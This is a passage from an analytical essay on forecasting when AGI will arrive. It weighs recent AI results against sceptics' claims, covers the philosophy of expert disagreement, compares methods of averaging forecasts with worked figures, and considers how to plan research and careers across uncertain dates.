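A reader can use these results in a forecast by comparing how probable each one was under two views, judging as if from mid-2025, before the results were known. The first view is that present methods, with the kinds of improvements laboratories already make, are nearly enough for AGI. The second is Benson-Tilsen's view that several essential ideas are missing. The numbers below are illustrative.

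| Result | Probability if present methods are nearly enough | Probability if essential ideas are missing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI settles at least 100 open mathematical problems by the end of 2026 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Mathematicians learn little from the proofs in the first few months | 60% | 75% | 0.8 |
| AI sharply speeds up the discovery of software flaws | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |
| METR's staff find none of the models' evaluation designs useful | 45% | 75% | 0.6 |

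The mathematics gets only 25% under the first view because few people with short timelines expected so much so soon. It gets as much as 10% under the second because Benson-Tilsen never said that AI couldn't solve hard problems with clear answers. (He also said in 2025 that he wouldn't be very surprised if AI learned to drive cars or run vending machines, so successes like those count only slightly against him.)

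Multiplying the four ratios gives about 1.4. A reader who began with equal trust in both views would now put 59% of her trust in the first. If the first view implies a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and the second implies 4%, her estimate rises from 22% to 25%. It would rise to 30% if she counted only the evidence from mathematics.

The results matter much more to someone with a stronger form of scepticism. Suppose she thought that language models could only recombine what people had written, and would have given the mathematical results a 0.5% chance. The results were then 50 times as likely on the other view as on hers. If she had trusted the two views equally, she should now give the other view 98% and her own 2%. But most people who abandon the stronger claim should probably move to Benson-Tilsen's, at least at first. They can accept that they were wrong about language models without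 becoming confident that AGI is near.

The four results aren't fully independent, so their product is only a rough guide. People may also choose probabilities that protect an opinion they already hold. A sceptic who now gives the mathematical results a 50% probability under her own view should check whether she said anything like that in 2025. Demski is on record as expecting that within about two years experienced mathematicians would achieve much more by using AI, and that the models of 2027 would do many of the things that make a clever doctoral student interesting. At least in mathematics, progress has been faster and gone further than he expected.

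### Which sceptical claims have held up?

| Claim | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No language model will learn from text that pushing a table moves what is on it (LeCun, 2022) | Failed |
| Errors pile up, so long answers almost always go wrong (LeCun) | Failed where a model can find and fix its mistakes |
| AI is nowhere near solving major open problems (Scientific American, February 2026) | Failed within months |
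| Language models won't originate many interesting mathematical concepts in the next few years (Benson-Tilsen) | Standing, but mathematicians have only begun to read the proofs |
| They won't match earlier models on 300 times less data in the next few years (Benson-Tilsen) | Standing, and easy to test |
| AI won't do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 (Marcus) | Undecided |
| They won't do insightful science unaided (Benson-Tilsen) | Too vague to mark |
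| AGI needs several more ideas (Benson-Tilsen) | Too vague to mark until somebody names one |

Each of the failed claims was that language models couldn't produce a particular kind of result. The claims that haven't been refuted mostly concern how a model gets its abilities, or how much data it needs. Sceptics could say that these were always the important claims. But they were also the hardest to refute, so their survival is weaker evidence than it looks.

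Even a fairly precise claim can leave room for argument. One commenter on *Do confident short timelines make sense?* thought that AI's poor ability to get things done (its agency) was a better reason to doubt short timelines than its lack of creativity. He said he would change his mind if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours on METR's tasks in March 2026, but OpenAI's agents had a 50% time horizon of only about two hours on the company's own research work in October. Whether he should change his mind depends on what he meant by "realistic".

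Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Bear Case* that language models do well on two kinds of problem: those where the user can read good sense into a vague answer, and those that resemble the training data. A generous reading can't explain a proof that Lean has checked, because Lean verifies every step. Resemblance to the training data could explain any success, since nobody has said how close the resemblance must be. Ruthenis could make that explanation testable by listing now some unsolved problems that he considers too different from the training data for language models to solve.

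Witten came close to naming one when he discussed the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the "mass gap", which is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. He told Mint that it has no earlier work like Balaban's to build on, and guessed that a solution is "pretty far off". A reader might give AI a 30% chance of solving it by the end of 2028 if present methods are nearly enough for AGI, and 5% if essential ideas are missing. A correct proof by then would favour the first view by six to one, which is stronger evidence than all the mathematics of 2026 provides, while failure would favour the second by only about 1.4 to one.

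## Combining forecasts that disagree

A reader can study all these arguments and still not know whether to side with Demski or Benson-Tilsen. She then has to decide how much weight to give each of them and everyone else who has published an AGI forecast.

### Whose forecast deserves weight

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied how a novice can choose between experts. According to the entry on disagreement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested looking at five things: the experts' arguments for their own views and against their rivals', how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

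Qualifications are less help in weighing forecasts about AGI than about most subjects. A professor of machine learning has shown that she can build and study models, but that doesn't show she can predict when a much better one will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50% when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote that no field of experts was devoted to such questions. There was therefore no expert consensus to support or contradict his forecast. A few groups now specialise in forecasting AI, but they haven't reached a consensus either.

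Track records suggest that machine-learning experts and skilled forecasters have different strengths. In the 2022 tournament, the experts predicted AI's test results more accurately than the forecasters did, but they were not more accurate overall. So it seems reasonable to trust the experts more about what AI will soon be able to do, and skilled forecasters more about how often an impressive advance has the large consequences people expect.

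Forecasts are easier to combine when they come in parts. Suppose a researcher says there is an 80% chance that AI will learn on the job by 2029, and a 75% chance that this would lead to AGI by the end of 2030. Multiplying these gives 60%. A reader could accept the 80%, which concerns the researcher's own work, but replace the 75% with a careful forecaster's 30%. The result is 24%, plus some probability for other routes to AGI.

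### Inside knowledge and personal interest

People at the leading laboratories know about models that outsiders haven't seen, but they also gain if investors and customers expect rapid progress. To allow for both, a reader can ask how likely someone at a laboratory would be to say the same thing if AGI were not close.

Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, then hears the head of a laboratory predict it by then. She thinks he would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so her estimate rises to 23%. If she had instead heard it from a researcher with the same knowledge but no financial stake, who would say it 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it weren't, her estimate should rise from 20% to 40%.

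A statement against the speaker's interest counts for much more. Suppose the head of the laboratory has a 5% chance of saying that AGI is decades away if it is close, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Hearing him say so should lower the reader's estimate of the probability that AGI is close from 20% to 6%.

If someone with shares in an AI company would give an early date whatever the truth, their forecast is no evidence either way and should not raise or lower an estimate. The same applies to a committed sceptic, and to a campaigner whose cause gets more attention if the danger is near.

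Inside knowledge is stronger evidence when an outsider can check it. METR's investigation at Anthropic was better evidence than another confident statement from Anthropic's staff would have been, because METR doesn't sell the models.

### One community, how many opinions?

In his exchange with Benson-Tilsen, Demski said that his timelines had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after he talked with Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped write, had then made him more confident in the shorter timeline.

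Counting Demski and Kokotajlo as two separate votes for early AGI partly counts Kokotajlo twice. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat may overlap in the same way on the other side.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

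independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many more join, the total never passes 2. Three strangers who reached their views separately would be worth more than the whole group.

Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI yet, because the errors aren't known. But a reader can ask where forecasters got their information. For example, many forecasts of early AGI use METR's time horizons, and a fault in those would push all of these forecasts in the same direction, even if the forecasters had never met.

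Forecasters who discuss their reasons can correct mistakes, so each may become more accurate even as their forecasts become less varied. They should probably write down their forecasts before talking, then publish both the original and revised versions. Some forecasters already try to state the probability they would reach alone, before adjusting for other people's opinions, so that the same opinion isn't counted repeatedly.

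Where that isn't possible, it is better to assign weights to groups than to individuals. If eight forecasters from one circle average 50% and two unconnected sceptics average 5%, weighting all ten equally gives 41%. Treating the circle as two independent people gives 27.5%.

### Should people split the difference?

Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it. In a well-known example by David Christensen, five friends share a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should then consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

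Under the Equal Weight View, if Demski and Benson-Tilsen are peers and there is no other relevant information, both should move to 32%.

The friends shouldn't conclude that the answer is $44, which neither of them got. Similarly, if one forecaster is sure that AGI will come around 2030 and another is sure it will come around 2060, giving their forecasts equal weight means assigning about a 50% chance to each period, not expecting AGI in 2045.

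Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence the two people were judging. He imagines two people who badly misread evidence that supports a probability of only 30%. One says 70% and the other 90%. They compromise on 80%, but that doesn't make 80% reasonable. Experts and superforecasters made a similar mistake about AI's test scores in 2022, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't have corrected it.

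Kelly's objection allows a reader to depart from the average if she can point to a mistake, but she can't infer one just from the disagreement. Defenders of equal weight insist that a reason for discounting someone's opinion must be independent of the opinion itself. By this standard, she could discount a forecaster's opinion because he hasn't tried a new model since 2023, but she couldn't argue that he must not understand the technology because he says 4%.

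Jennifer Lackey argues that people who start with overwhelming evidence don't have to revise their view when a peer disagrees. If a colleague says that 2 + 2 isn't 4, it is more sensible to suspect that something is wrong with the colleague than to doubt the arithmetic. No one's evidence about AGI is nearly that strong, so this exception doesn't give either side much reason to hold to its forecast.

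Peter van Inwagen suggests that a person may also have reason to stand firm because she has an insight she can't put into words. Many researchers feel they have such an insight about AI. But as Richard Feldman replies, the other person may have one too. Strong intuitions on both sides therefore leave the two roughly even, but an employee who has used an unreleased model has evidence that an outsider lacks.

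Two people are rarely exactly equal judges of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to body weight: two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you should usually act as if they weigh the same. So a reader who can't tell whether Demski or Benson-Tilsen is the better judge can start by giving their forecasts equal weight.

*With All Due Respect* supports equal weight as a long-run policy, using considerations of accuracy to prove that a person should, *on average*, give her peers as much weight as herself. This leaves room for exceptions. Philosophers haven't settled the matter. Justin, in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends compromise between peers but notes that severe critics already consider the view defeated. Critics also point out that someone who believes in compromising with peers should presumably compromise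 with philosophers who reject that view.

If a forecaster averages her view with one person's at a time, the result depends on the order in which she meets them. Suppose she starts at 60%, meets someone at 4%, and moves to the midpoint, 32%. She then meets someone at 20% and moves to 26%. If she had met them in the other order, she would have finished at 22%. The order shouldn't matter, so it is better to keep a list of everyone's original forecasts and average them all at once, which gives 28%.

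### What an average can and can't do

For any set of forecasts, the Brier score of the arithmetic mean equals the forecasters' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. Lower scores are better, so averaging 60% and 4% beats the expected score from picking one of the two at random, whether or not the event happens.

| | Brier score if AGI arrives by 2030 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
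| Forecaster who says 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Forecaster who says 4% | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Score of the 32% average | 0.46 | 0.10 |

But the average doesn't beat the better of the two forecasters in either column. Someone with good reason to think one of them is the better judge loses accuracy by weighting the two equally.

A reader who has examined the evidence can include her own estimate in the average, weighted by how much she knows. She should avoid raising the average afterwards to account for evidence such as fast-growing time horizons, which the forecasters had probably allowed for already. Only evidence they hadn't seen, or had clearly misjudged, justifies a further change.

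### Two ways to average 60% and 4%

The arithmetic mean isn't the only choice. Many forecasters prefer to average odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 60% chance is odds of 3/2, and a 4% chance is odds of 1/24. The geometric mean of the two is

√(3/2 × 1/24) = √(1/16) = 1/4.

Odds of 1/4 correspond to a probability of 20%. (For *n* forecasters, multiply all the odds and take the *n*th root.)

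The choice between 32% and 20% could change a decision. If a precaution costs 10 units and is worth 40 if AGI arrives by 2030, its expected benefit is 12.8 at 32%, which is more than it costs, but only 8 at 20%.

The geometric mean of odds has a better record than the arithmetic mean on ordinary questions. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods on 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 questions about world politics, and found that the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. But giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the method, and improved the arithmetic mean's score to 0.122. All of these questions have resolved, so they are only weak evidence about how to forecast a one-off event that may be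 decades away.

One plausible reason for this record is that forecasters who know more tend to give more extreme probabilities. A commenter on the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated people who follow the same news but stop reading at different times. Those who read further usually gave probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. Averaging odds gives these extreme forecasts more influence, and it did better in the simulation.

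This becomes a weakness if the extreme forecaster is merely overconfident. If the sceptic said 0.1% instead of 4%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 32% to 30%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 20% to under 4%. If he said 0%, the geometric mean would fall to zero, even if a thousand other people disagreed.

The geometric mean can also give inconsistent timelines. In this example, two forecasters each give a probability of AGI by 2030 and by 2040, which together imply a probability that it arrives between those years.

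| | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Second forecaster | 4% | 20% | 16% |
| Arithmetic mean | 32% | 50% | 18% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 20% | 50% | 18% |

In the last row, 50% minus 20% is 30%, not 18%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* has a similar example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three forecasters each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. People can rescale the figures, but then the result for one event depends on which others they asked about. Anyone who uses this method for timelines should pool the probabilities of arrival *by* each date and calculate any other probabilities from those.

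The assumptions behind each method become clearer when new evidence arrives. Suppose some news is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't, and both forecasters agree about that. Their probabilities rise to 82% and 11%. The geometric mean of odds is then 43%, and the reader gets the same result by updating her earlier geometric mean of 20%. With the arithmetic mean, she gets 59% if she updates her earlier mean of 32%, but 46% if she averages the new forecasts. These two results match if she also gives the first forecaster more weight, because he had considered such news about twice as likely as the second had. So the arithmetic mean suits a reader who treats the forecasters as rival theories and adjusts her trust in them as she learns more.

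That description seems to fit Demski and Benson-Tilsen better. They have seen much the same evidence and disagree mainly about whether essential ideas are missing. The 32% figure is easier to defend if one of them is basically right and the reader can't tell which, and the 20% figure is if the reader thinks each has a partial view of the same facts and both are well calibrated.

If Demski and Benson-Tilsen had independent evidence, a reader should combine their likelihood ratios rather than use either mean. Suppose both had started from 10%. Demski's 60% then requires the likelihood ratio of 13.5 from the previous section, and Benson-Tilsen's 4% requires one of 0.375. Multiplying both ratios by the starting odds of 1/9 gives odds of about 0.56, or a probability of 36%. For similar reasons, some researchers push a pooled forecast further from 50%, because each person holds only part of the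 evidence. There is little reason to do that here because the two had shared their evidence at length.

The forecasts used matter at least as much as the method of combining them. Demski's forecast was near 30% by the end of the exchange. Using 30% instead of 60% for Demski lowers the arithmetic mean from 32% to 17%, and the geometric mean of odds from 20% to 12%.

### Mixing models instead of people

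A reader can also skip the people and average over the possibilities they disagree about. Let *w* be the probability that present methods suffice for AGI, with the kinds of improvement laboratories already make. Let *S* be the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if they do suffice, and *M* the chance if essential ideas are missing. Then

P(AGI by 2030) = *wS* + (1 − *w*)*M*.

This example uses 70% for *S*, because developers could run out of time or money even if present methods suffice, and 5% for *M*, because someone might find the missing ideas quickly. Equal weights give a forecast of 37.5%. To reach 60%, the reader would need to be (60 − 5)/(70 − 5), or about 85%, sure that present methods suffice. If she were certain that they don't, her forecast would still be 5%, so someone who says 4% must also expect the missing ideas to take longer to find.

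This can help check a forecast. If Demski had used these values for *S* and *M*, his move from 60% to 30% would mean that his confidence in present methods had fallen from 85% to 38%. Many people who would say "60% by 2030" might hesitate to say they were 85% sure that present methods are missing nothing essential.

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from *w* = 50%, *S* = 70% and *M* = 5%.

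| Input | Range tried | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| *w*: present methods suffice | 20% to 80% | 18% to 57% |
| *S*: AGI by 2030 if they do | 40% to 85% | 23% to 45% |
| *M*: AGI by 2030 if they don't | 1% to 15% | 36% to 43% |

The first input matters most because people disagree about it more and because a ten-point change in it moves the result by 6.5 points, compared with 5 points for either of the others.

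For a committed sceptic, *M* matters more than *S*. If she gives present methods only a 10% chance of sufficing, changing *S* over the same range moves her answer from about 9% to 13%, while changing *M* moves it from 8% to 21%. She has more to gain from thinking about how quickly a large, well-funded field could find what language models lack than from another argument about the models themselves.

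Two possibilities may also be too few. Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance that present methods suffice, 30% that one idea is missing and 30% that several are. If the chances of AGI by 2030 in these cases are 70%, 25% and 5%, her total is 37%. If she had merged the last two cases and used 5% for both, her total would have been 31%.

The word "suffice" should have the same meaning throughout. A reader who counts a major new training method as an improvement of the usual kind should raise *w*, but she should also lower *S*, because somebody still has to invent the method in time. Raising *w* without lowering *S* would bias her forecast toward an early date.

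### What 2030 will show

If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, that will favour the forecaster who said 60% over the one who said 4% by 60/4, or 15 to 1, and a reader who had trusted them equally should then give the first forecaster 94% of her trust. If it doesn't arrive by then, that will favour the second forecaster by only 96/40, or 2.4 to 1, and she should give the second forecaster 71%.

Another four years without AGI wouldn't refute the people who now think it more likely than not to arrive in that time, because they gave non-arrival a 40% chance. It would be much stronger evidence against someone who had said 95%, favouring the 4% forecaster over her by 19 to 1.

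Non-arrival would be slightly stronger evidence about the methods than about the forecasters. With the values of *S* and *M* used above, it is 95% likely if ideas are missing and 30% likely if present methods suffice, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. A reader who gave present methods a 50% chance of sufficing should lower that to 24%.

It also matters why AGI hasn't arrived. If governments or laboratories stopped the work for two years, both forecasters could fairly say that they hadn't had such a pause in mind. Suppose each would have halved their probability of AGI by 2030 on learning of the pause, to 30% and 2%. Non-arrival by 2030 would then favour the sceptic by only 1.4 to 1.

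After 2030, the reader will need new forecasts from both forecasters, because she can't tell from the old ones what comes next. Suppose the first forecaster, who had expected progress to slow once spending stopped growing, now gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the following five years, and the second gives it 6%. If she puts 29% of the weight on the first forecast and 71% on the second, her own estimate should be about 10%.

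The two sides can also make the test fairer by agreeing now on what would count as AGI and who will judge it. Otherwise, if a system does most office work but still needs close supervision, both could claim to have been right. They can learn something before 2030 by comparing forecasts of earlier events. The first forecaster might give a 60% chance that AI will complete month-long research projects unsupervised by the end of 2028, and the second 15%. Success would then favour the first forecaster by 4 to 1, and failure would favour the second by about 2 to 1.

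### Planning for a range of dates

People have to choose careers, research projects and laws before they know when AGI will arrive. Toby Ord argues that they should plan for the whole range of credible dates, and that waiting for the uncertainty to clear means responding hastily later. He points out that Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of transformative AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

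The later AGI comes, the less the world will resemble today's. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, voters may feel very differently about AI, and American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. A plan that depends on today's officials or executives is therefore less useful if AGI comes later.

Slow projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including planning, writing and publishing. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

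Others reply that most people should concentrate on scenarios where AGI arrives early, even if those are less likely, because the same work does more good in them. In those scenarios, fewer people will have time to help, today's systems are more like the ones that will matter, and a rushed transition is probably more dangerous.

That argument depends on how much more effective the work is. If the chance of AGI by 2030 is *p*, work that helps only in that case must be (1 − *p*)/*p* times as effective as work that helps only if AGI comes later to have the same expected value. The last column of the table shows the share of expected value that a project keeps if it finishes at the end of 2030 and is useless once AGI exists.

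| Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | How much more effective early-date work must be | Value kept by a project that finishes at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 times | 96% |
| 20% | 4 times | 80% |
| 32% | 2.1 times | 68% |
| 60% | 0.7 times | 40% |

If early AGI has a 32% chance, work aimed at it needs to be only about twice as effective as work aimed at later dates, which seems quite plausible for a neglected problem, but at 4% it would have to be exceptional. The case for early-date work is stronger if the work is also useful later, as its supporters say it usually is. If it is then half as valuable as work designed for later dates, the figures in the middle column halve.

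Even someone who sees a 60% chance that AGI will arrive before slow projects pay off shouldn't reject all of them. If a slow project would otherwise do three times as much good as the best quick alternative, it still has 1.2 times the alternative's expected value after losing 60% of its own.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people trying to reduce existential risk already put far too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. He said this was why he wanted to argue that AGI isn't extremely likely to come that soon. Ord partly agrees. He thinks governments, universities and the wider public should prepare more for early AGI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging against it to betting on it.

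Nobody seems to have a full count of who is working on what, so it is hard to tell whether they are right. The answer also depends on the kind of work. Ord recalls that Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" about ten years ago, when Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. If AGI is still ten years away, a field founded now could be just as useful by then, but one founded in 2032 may come too late.
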